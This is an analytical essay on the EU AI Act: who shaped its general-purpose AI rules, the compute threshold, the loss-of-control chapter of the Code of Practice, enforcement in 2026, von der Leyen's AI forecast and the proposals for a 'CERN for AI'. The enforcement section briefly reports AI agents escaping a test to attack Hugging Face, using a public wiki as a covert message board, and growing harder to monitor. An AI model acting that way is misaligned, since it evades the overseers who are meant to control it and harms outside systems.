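By July 2023 FLI was making a different case. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) told the EU's negotiators to look beyond ChatGPT to systems that could carry out actions or plan over longer periods. They cited Sam Altman's admission that OpenAI was a little scared of its technology, and Demis Hassabis's expectation that Google DeepMind's next model, Gemini, would be able to plan. FLI was clearly carrying executives' claims to lawmakers. But the Gemini claim concerned a product expected within months, which made it a much safer basis for a law than a predicted date for AGI. The advice has also proved sound, since agents caused the incidents that European regulators were investigating in 2026.

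The final Act requires every developer to document its models, however weak, which can be justified by responsibility along the supply chain. It also places extra duties on developers of the strongest models, given the dangers expected from them. FLI had not asked for this structure. Brakel and Uuk opposed a separate class for foundation models because companies might change how they sold their models to escape the stricter rules.

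*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in September 2023 by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed separate tiers of requirements that would increase with a model's risk. It followed two years of research.

The Act calls its upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* summarises systemic risk as a large effect on the EU market, or foreseeable harm to health, security, rights or society that can spread at scale. This covers large-scale disinformation as well as loss of human control over an AI system.

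The Act states the worry about AI escaping human control most plainly in recital 110, part of its explanatory preamble. The recital lists models "making copies of themselves" and problems of control when a model does not follow human intent. It attributes these concerns to "international approaches", and the phrase about copies also appears in a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023. The closest matching text on this point came from governments, though think tanks may have influenced the G7.

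### France, Germany and Italy object

Spain, chairing talks among the member states, made early progress on tiers that autumn. Then France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they did not want "untested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under the proposal, there would be no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

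The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. The best known were Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

The three governments' worry was reasonable, since a company with a few dozen staff would find paperwork harder than Google would. But it was a better argument against heavy duties on every model than against a top tier, because no European company was then known to have trained a model large enough to fall into that tier.

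American companies lobbied too. In an October paper to negotiators, Google (2023) argued that any extra tier should depend on what models could do in tests, not on compute, the number of users or training data. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, including which models to cover.

The Commission offered a weaker text that kept the tiers, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the result as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. The three governments and Google got a code of practice to fill in the details, but the legal duties behind it and the fines remained.

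### The 10²⁵ line

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing this threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the tier if it considers them just as capable.

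Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. In late 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models that outsiders believed exceeded the compute threshold.

A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated, however. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year, it takes log 100 ÷ log 5, or about 2.9 years, to grow a hundredfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that each year they need only a third of the previous year's compute to do so.

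| Years after the largest run reaches 10²⁵ | Largest run (FLOP) | The line as a share of the largest run | Compute needed to match the original model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 20% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 4% | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 0.8% | 3.7 × 10²³ |

On these assumptions, after three years the threshold would cover models trained with less than a hundredth of the leading model's compute. It would also miss a new model that matched the original one using a twenty-seventh of the compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

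The first problem may not matter much for safety because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute said of "frontier AI", an old model does not become safer when better ones appear. The problem mostly adds to officials' work, since they must supervise more companies as more models cross the threshold.

The Act defines the capabilities that put a model in the upper tier as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition moves as AI improves while the numerical threshold stays fixed. A developer with a three-year-old design could fairly say that its model exceeds the threshold but is far from the frontier. The Commission can amend the threshold and add other measures without a new Act, so it could introduce the capability tests that Google wanted.

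Some lawyers object to having a category for general-purpose AI at all. The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* (2024) reports that scholars who found the classification "vague and complex" proposed three tiers. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, considers the category inconsistent with regulating by risk. In an earlier version, he thanked CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, for supporting the research, which he described as independent. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, are more favourable. They see a shift from reacting to technology to anticipating it, but question whether the rules are enforceable or will last.

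### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells companies how to comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that every developer of an upper-tier model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and AI that improves other AI. The developer must look for signs of these in its model, define levels of risk, decide in advance which level is unacceptable, and add safeguards before release if the model comes too close to that level.

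The Code also requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of years or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. An executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away would have trouble giving the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a much later estimate for dangerous capabilities. Companies need not publish their estimates in full, which limits what outside forecasters can learn from them.

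Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that humans could lose control of AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was one of his vice-chairs. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. The Future Society and FLI took part in the wider consultation.

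Two people from policy institutes therefore helped write the official text, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a similar idea appearing in an earlier report. They still had to satisfy the Commission and answer the companies' objections, and the Act had already settled much of what the Code could require.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

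The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains part of the Code and includes a checklist for deciding who in a company must oversee a risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. A written limit on risk will not achieve much if nobody in particular has the authority to delay a launch.

### Enforcement since August 2026

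The general-purpose rules took effect in August 2025, but models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply, according to Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding documents, testing models and ordering companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine companies €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

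The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about upper-tier models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already talking to the Office.

In September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. OpenAI had already reported that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it, and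 the spokesman would not say when the report arrived.

The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face exposed a more serious gap. The agents had escaped from a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays the New York Times' description of the case as a murky area for enforcement. A developer could well lose control of a model first inside its own laboratory, where the model is still unfamiliar and the safeguards for customers are not yet in place. The exemption makes sense for ordinary products, which rarely affect anyone outside the laboratory before their release.

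Staffing is another limit. The Commission told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team, which is little more than one for each company that received a request. It has asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people work on general-purpose AI alone by 2030. Until then, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that helped organise a letter calling for firm enforcement, wants officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A fixed compute threshold makes that harder because more companies cross it as they train larger models.

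In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The same month, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French centre CeSIA urged EU leaders to use every power in the AI Act. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the three groups object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want officials to be able to check those declarations, including the figures for compute.

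The EU also amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give businesses more time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendments did not delay enforcement of the general-purpose rules.

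The 2024 Act scheduled the rules for most high-risk uses for August 2026, a year after those for general-purpose models, and the delay has widened that gap to more than two years. Rules about loss of control, which were not in the Commission's 2021 draft, are already in force, while the protections the Commission began with, for uses such as recruitment, are still to come. The rights groups that helped to get general-purpose models into the Act did not campaign for that order.

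### Whose proposals became law

| Proposal | Who made it, and when | In the final Act? | Other likely origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover AI that has no single purpose | FLI, August 2021 | Yes | Member states' drafts; alarm after ChatGPT |
| Developers inform businesses that use their models | FLI, May 2022 | Yes | ALLAI and other groups |
| Outside assessment before release | FLI, May 2022 | No | |
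| Developers check who their customers are | FLI, July 2023 | No | |
| A European AI Office | FLI, July 2023 | Yes | Parliament's position of June 2023 |
| Stricter tiers for riskier models | The Future Society, September 2023 | Yes | Parliament's rules for foundation models |
| Leave details to codes | Google, October 2023 | Partly | France, Germany and Italy |

FLI's best claim to influence is that it raised the subject early. Slovenia added an article on general-purpose AI to the member states' draft in November 2021, three months after FLI's first paper and a year before ChatGPT. But that article largely exempted developers, the opposite of what FLI wanted.

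Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. FLI's 2022 definition lists question answering and translation among the functions of general-purpose AI, as does the definition the member states adopted later that year. FLI was commenting on the Slovenian draft at the time, so both lists probably come from that draft. FLI's 2023 definition is closer to the final one, but Brakel and Uuk said they had put it together from the member states' and Parliament's texts.

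FLI also said that the German MEP Axel Voss had proposed a version of its 2022 recommendation, but did not establish that he got it from FLI. Voss has since become a critic of the Commission, and said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

Some who argued over the draft now have official roles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the panel of 60 scientists that advises the AI Office, was one of the Cambridge researchers who wrote *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). His vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, led The Future Society's European work during the negotiations. Both were appointed after the Act was finished, so their roles are poor evidence of who shaped it. The appointments may matter more for the threshold, because the panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that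 falls below 10²⁵ FLOP.

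## The Commission President's claim that AI would soon approach human reasoning

The AI Act gives no date for AGI, but in May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. When a campaign group asked for the basis of this claim, the Commission named four people, three of whom ran American technology companies. Officials rarely disclose the sources for claims in their speeches, so this is the best-documented case of executives' timeline claims reaching a European leader.

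### How "some say" became "we expect"

In her best-known early warning about AI, von der Leyen gave no date. ANSA (2023) reports that in her September 2023 State of the Union speech she recalled a call by "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had organised that statement, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed it. So their views had already reached her, though alongside those of many academics who had no AI products to sell. She proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change.

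Seven weeks later, at the Bletchley Park summit, von der Leyen said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She added that some people said five years and others disagreed. She called scientists' independence essential and wanted them to have public money, access to supercomputers and freedom to point out risks.

In February 2025, von der Leyen gave a nearer date but still attributed it to others. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she told the AI summit in Paris (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On 20 May, she said in Brussels that when the EU negotiated its current budget, the Commission had thought AI would not come close to human reasoning until about 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by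 President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

The predicted date had hardly changed since Paris, because a year from February 2025 is early 2026. But in Paris von der Leyen had attributed the view to unnamed people ("some expect"), and now it was the Commission's own ("we expect").

The Commission President didn't say whose forecast the 2050 date was. Surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s often pointed to the middle of the century, but the researchers were usually asked when machines would match people at nearly everything, which is harder than approaching human reasoning. Some of the apparent 24-year change may therefore come from comparing forecasts of two different events.

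Von der Leyen used the claim to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its current seven-year budget from the start, and less than 4% was available for surprises. She cited AI, floods and heatwaves as examples of why this was too little. The better reason for flexibility was that expectations of AI had changed so much in about five years and could do so again. Her argument did not need a confident forecast, because if the Commission knew what AI would do in 2026, it could have planned the spending in advance.

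### The request and the reply

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a Dublin campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. EU law gives residents a right to see the institutions' documents, with some exceptions, and officials normally have 15 working days to answer. The Commission took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025).

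The Italian news site reports that the Commission said the claim was based on its staff's professional knowledge and an analysis of the scientific literature. It named Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio. ICCL's later letter to von der Leyen and the news report by Combs (2025), *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, mentioned only the three executives.

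Leaving out Bengio made the Commission look more dependent on industry than its reply suggested. His warnings about advanced AI meant he was not a neutral choice, but he is an academic with no product to promote, and the European Commission has since put him on its scientific panel. Still, one academic and an unspecified body of literature are weak support for a date, particularly when the other three people named profit if governments believe it.

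The executives' forecasts did not clearly support the claim either. Amodei had allowed for 2026 or much later, Huang had said five years on one definition of AGI, and Altman's "few thousand days" referred to superintelligence. An official who trusted all three could have written that AI might approach human reasoning in 2026, but "we expect" was a stronger claim.

The reply also contained at least one link that apparently came from ChatGPT, which usually labels the web addresses it supplies. An official may have looked for supporting sources after ICCL's request arrived, in which case part of the justification in the reply was found months after the speech. The label does not show that ChatGPT wrote the reply. A draft of the speech, or an email from its writer, would be much better evidence of what had persuaded the Commission in May.

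ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Kris Shrishak, the ICCL fellow who led the work, argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in public documents, even when staff have checked the output. According to L'Indipendente, ICCL also suspected a breach of the Commission's own guidelines against staff putting AI-generated content in official communications. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson said that "there is always human oversight" and that the Commission had its own GPT tool, though that doesn't explain a link from OpenAI's public one.

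The complaint does not appear to have led to a published decision. In October 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to keep better records of AI use, but in a different case, about outside experts who assess applications for EU money (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026). In an earlier inquiry, the European Ombudsman had suggested that the Commission consider telling people when AI had helped to prepare a reply to them, which is close to what ICCL wanted.

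### The open letter and the Commission's answer

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw her statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported signatories from Europe, Britain and North America. A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200.

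The signatories called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate", according to the text reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. They described the executives' forecasts as marketing, driven by profit and ideology. They wrote that she had damaged Europe's reputation for reliable science and fed a speculative bubble by repeating the forecasts without independent checks. They asked her to retract the claim, examine companies' marketing more carefully and seek impartial evidence.

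They also worried about the Commission's staff, who have to assess what AI companies tell them while regulating those companies. This is their best argument, because an official in the AI Office who doubts a company's account of its model should not have to contradict the president as well. On the other hand, an official who expects rapid progress may examine the next model more closely, but would still need a better basis for that expectation than the company's word.

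The letter made a weaker case against the forecast's accuracy. Nearly fourteen months remained before the forecast could fail, and the signatories offered no competing date. They objected that the executives' statements did not rest on "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast can be formally proved, including a forecast that progress will be slow.

According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year. It said that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should stay flexible. A spokesperson said responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios" rather than "guessing the future".

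The Commission could fairly distinguish approaching human reasoning from reaching human level. Its November description of several scenarios was a better argument for a flexible budget, but it was hard to reconcile with von der Leyen's statement in May that "we expect this to happen already next year", which predicted a single outcome and named the year.

A think-tank report later quoted the speech as a sign that European leaders took short timelines seriously. The report attributed the forecast to von der Leyen and did not mention the executives it came from.

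In June 2026 the Commission President had a more immediate concern, access to existing AI models. ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that she spoke of a shared interest in letting Europeans and Americans "safely use the best AI models". Days earlier, the American government had told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models.

### Whether the claim moved money or law

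Critics argued that talk of AGI had already shaped EU policy. They mainly cited a sentence in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published six weeks before the budget speech. The Commission wrote that the next generation of frontier AI models was "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak (2025), in *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, called this a wholesale acceptance of the companies' view. He and Birhane later wrote that the plan built speculation into policy, and listed ways this might harm the public.

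The sentence gives no year, and the word "towards" commits the Commission to very little. The dates of the spending also make it hard to attribute the spending to talk of AGI.

| Measure | When | Could claims about AGI or human reasoning have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly €200 million in cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft | 2020–2024 | No, because the payments came first |
| €10 billion for AI factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers | Under way by February 2025 | Probably not; the EU was already building public supercomputers |
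| €50 billion from the InvestAI programme, meant to bring total investment to €200 billion | February 2025 | Possibly; von der Leyen announced it in the Paris speech |
| Gigafactories, much larger computing centres for training AI | February and April 2025 | Yes, in part |
| About €7 million over three years for the Commission's own chatbot | Cost disclosed by November 2025 | Probably not; it uses existing technology |
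| The €2 trillion budget proposal for 2028–2034 | July 2025 | Very little |

Shrishak's own account weakens the case for cause and effect. He traces the Commission's preference for more data centres and more data back to at least 2021, before ChatGPT, and says the new element in 2025 was the language about AGI. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) made a similar observation in *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"*. It thought the Commission saw the EU as a possible leader in a race to AGI, but found the plan very general and largely a restatement of existing initiatives.

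The gigafactories are the critics' best example. Under the plan, the Commission would support data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips to train very large models. A city doesn't need computing on that scale to plan bus timetables with AI. The investment makes most sense to someone who expects much bigger models to be much better, which is close to what the AGI sentence predicts. But a government could also want gigafactories because the United States and China have them, or because it dislikes renting computers from foreign companies. In Paris, von der Leyen spoke at length about Europe's place in a global race.

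PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports that a year after the plan, the EU had 19 AI factories, while the gigafactories were still "coming soon". The gigafactories, the part of the plan that depended most on expecting AGI, had therefore advanced least.

The budget had other causes too. Euronews (2025) reported in July that von der Leyen openly said six years of successive crises had inspired it. She called the proposal "more flexible" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. If the EU kept its flexible share at 4%, a €2 trillion budget would leave €80 billion over seven years for all pandemics, wars, floods and new technologies. She could have argued for a larger flexible share without mentioning AI.

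The claim had even less influence on the law. The EU had adopted the AI Act a year before the speech, and its main change to the Act since then has been to delay the rules for most high-risk uses. Ministers who expected AI to approach human reasoning within months would have had little reason to want that delay.

The dates cannot rule out a subtler effect. The president's talk of AGI may have made an expensive computing project easier to defend in a meeting, or made a sceptical official less willing to object. Minutes and internal drafts might show whether it did. Without them, the evidence shows at most that AGI language accompanied spending the Commission already had several reasons to want.

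### What AI could do in 2026

Von der Leyen never said what would count as approaching human reasoning, so her forecast is easier to satisfy. Three kinds of evidence are still useful: tests that compare models with people, new mathematics, and work that models complete on their own.

| Test | Early score | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
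| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics problems | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar interactive environments | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup) |

The first early score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), published in the month of the budget speech. The late ARC scores, which ARC Prize verified, come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). People could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment when the test came out. Astra also solved them all in November, but with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The gap between 70.3% and 100% shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model.

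Open problems in mathematics have no known answers to train on, so training aimed at the tests can't explain AI's success on them, as it might partly explain high test scores. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Both came with versions that a computer can check, so nobody has to take the companies' word that the reasoning is correct.

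Models did less well when they had to work alone on problems without a clear answer. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents, when given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, completed an estimated 46% unaided, up from 23% in March. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results.

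AI did approach human reasoning in 2026, as von der Leyen said it would. In mathematics it went well beyond what most people can do, and on some problems it got further than specialists had in decades. It remained less reliable at judging the quality of research. People still dispute whether this amounts to AGI, but she had not promised AGI. The older forecast of 2050 was badly wrong, and the signatories were mistaken to call her statement inaccurate.

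The Commission President deserves only limited credit for this claim. "Approach" is vague, and the Commission could probably have said that AI was approaching human reasoning even if progress had been somewhat slower. A forecast that a model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026 would have been far riskier, and more useful to an official.

### Why a correct forecast can still have a poor source

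The signatories' objection to the Commission's sources holds even if the forecast came true, because officials had to decide in May 2025 how much weight to give the executives, without knowing the results of 2026.

Suppose officials face 100 forecasts of this kind, of which 20 will come true. (All the numbers are invented.) Executives, who benefit from optimism, announce that the event is coming in 18 of the 20 cases where it will happen and in 48 of the 80 where it will not. Of their 66 announcements, 18 are right, or 27%. An announcement therefore raises the probability from 20% to 27%, which hardly justifies citing it in a speech.

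Suppose independent scientists are more cautious. They announce the event in 14 of the 20 true cases and only 8 of the 80 false ones, so they are right 14 times out of 22, or 64%. They miss more real breakthroughs than the executives do, but their announcements give officials much stronger evidence. Asking three executives instead of one would not provide equally strong evidence, because executives have similar interests and watch the same trends.

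On these figures, an official who regularly relied on the executives would be wrong nearly three times out of four, so one who relied on them in a case that came true was lucky. Real executives may be more reliable than the invented ones, since those at Anthropic and OpenAI could see results from unreleased models. But the Commission could have asked for those results, under confidentiality if necessary, and had its own scientists assess them.

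This would have met the standard von der Leyen set at Bletchley Park. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, already studied AI, and the Commission was working with Bengio and other outside experts on the code of practice. In spring 2025, these researchers could have told her what models could do, which tests the models still failed and how widely informed people disagreed about the next two years. She could then have said that AI might approach human reasoning as early as 2026 but that nobody could be sure. That would have supported a flexible budget at least as well as what she did say.

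## The Centre for Future Generations' proposals to the European Commission

Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council in July 2024, ten months before her forecast about human reasoning. The council would pool Europe's resources as CERN does for particle physics. Over about the next year and a half, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, advised the Commission on how ambitious it should be. CFG designed a "CERN for AI" that would cost at least €30 billion, and responded to people who thought AI was mostly hype. In December 2025 it asked von der Leyen to commission a report on preparing Europe for AGI.

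### Earlier versions of a CERN for AI

The phrase was at least six years old by then. In 2018 Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, in *A European Vision for AI*, used it for CLAIRE, the network of AI laboratories they wanted to create. They planned centres of excellence across Europe and a central hub with computers and robotics laboratories. Researchers would visit the hub, but none would hold a permanent post there.

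In June 2023, CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* noted that British and American leaders were now discussing the idea, and said it would be "tragic" if the EU missed its chance to lead. Blair and Hague had compared their Sentinel laboratory to CERN the same month. The Commission's science advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*.

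The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its plan on 4 September 2024, seven weeks after von der Leyen's proposal. CFG's *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) openly presented the plan as advice on making her idea work. CFG therefore can't claim credit for the idea, but it could still have influenced the design, since The Next Web (2024) reported that details were scarce.

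### A €30 billion laboratory

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, argued that Europe had spread its money too thinly. The largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as much compute as the largest of 2010, and no European government or company could afford to keep up alone. The EU's eight shared supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips in total, many of an older generation, while Microsoft reportedly aimed to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

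The Centre for Future Generations proposed one hub for researchers, with one to five computing sites, and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years to pay for competitive computing. The hub's scientists would try several approaches to making advanced AI trustworthy, because nobody yet knew how.

The €30 billion budget was large by EU standards but not by the industry's. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, explains that the EU capped its investment in one AI factory at €400 million, enough to buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest "superchips". At €80,000 each, the whole budget would buy 375,000 of them if the laboratory spent nothing on staff or electricity, fewer than the 400,000 that Google alone had ordered.

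*Building CERN for AI* also proposes that the laboratory's programme directors pay outside teams to pursue risky ideas, as they do at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The laboratory would employ its own researchers too, because work on powerful models needs tight security and people who can combine the results. Member governments would have the final say, and Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join from the start.

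CFG's case did not depend on a date for AGI. Juijn and colleagues correctly wrote that highly capable autonomous agents might arrive within a few years if progress continued. They also wrote that the next few months could "make or break" the project, but the Commission took thirteen months to announce its own version.

### What the Commission set up

In October 2025 the European Commission announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen said the science strategy reflected the "CERN of AI" approach, but RAISE has little in common with CFG's design.

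| | CFG's plan | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One research hub with one to five computing sites | A virtual institute that links existing laboratories |
| Purpose | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI, eventually at the frontier | Basic research on AI, and help for scientists in every field to use it |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | €108 million for a pilot in 2026–27 |
| Legal form | A Joint Undertaking, a partnership body under the EU treaty | A pilot within existing EU funding programmes |
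| Control | A board of member governments, with two expert boards | Still to be agreed, with an academic advisory board |

CFG's laboratory would have spent about 200 times as much per year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of CFG's proposed budget was for computing, which the Commission was pursuing through its gigafactories. Virkkunen also announced competitions to develop frontier models. The Commission was therefore pursuing much of what CFG wanted, but in separate programmes. It left out the single institution with strong leadership, which was CFG's main remedy for Europe's tendency to spread its funding too thinly.

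Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says that the Commission's initiatives fall far short and calls for a real pan-European research centre. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had seen this risk early, complaining in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that previous proposals "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". It repeated the point in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, while the Commission was preparing the strategy.

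The Commission chose the narrower version anyway. It states in its strategy that its science advisers' recommendations informed the text, and such an acknowledgement is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence for influence. The only evidence for CFG's influence is a consultation reply and a shared name.

### Replies to the sceptics

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) made a case for spending billions that depended on AI continuing to improve. In 2025 it examined that assumption in a long report, *Beyond the AI Hype*, and a shorter set of questions and answers with the same title. Its staff reviewed the literature on hype and talked informally to colleagues and experts in the EU. They concluded that AI might transform society "within years rather than decades", although some start-ups were overvalued and some companies only pretended to use AI. CFG had already asked for €30 billion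 on much the same view, so it was not a neutral judge.

CFG responded to the sceptical argument that AI was a financial bubble. It conceded that investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its revenue, compared with 12 times for ordinary software companies, but replied that the revenue was real and growing. It estimated that GPT-4 and its variants had earned about $3.4 billion after costing perhaps $100 million to train. The comparison omits the cost of running the models for customers, as CFG acknowledged, and OpenAI was still losing money.

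Another objection was that companies train their models to pass tests. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) responded by citing studies of professional work. In one, doctors diagnosed 74% of cases correctly on their own and 76% with AI, while the AI alone diagnosed 90% correctly. The study supports CFG's view of what AI can do, but it also shows that people may gain little from a capable tool until they learn when to trust it.

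In arguing for its laboratory, CFG had also relied on a study that reported large gains among scientists using AI to discover materials. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the study's author was a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

CFG answered the objection that AI still makes silly mistakes by saying that businesses were finding uses for it anyway, often with a person checking the output. It reported that OpenAI's models invented facts in 3.5% of document summaries in late 2023 and 0.8% in early 2025, but had not clearly improved on open-ended questions.

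CFG's best argument distinguished AI from earlier fashions such as the metaverse. AI can reach millions of people at once through devices they already own. It can also help researchers build better AI, whereas virtual-reality headsets do not help engineers design better headsets. By autumn 2026, Amodei was blaming AI's role in its own development for progress he considered dangerously fast. CFG's main conclusion has held up much better than the view that AI would fade as the metaverse did.

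### How the 2030–2040 window came about

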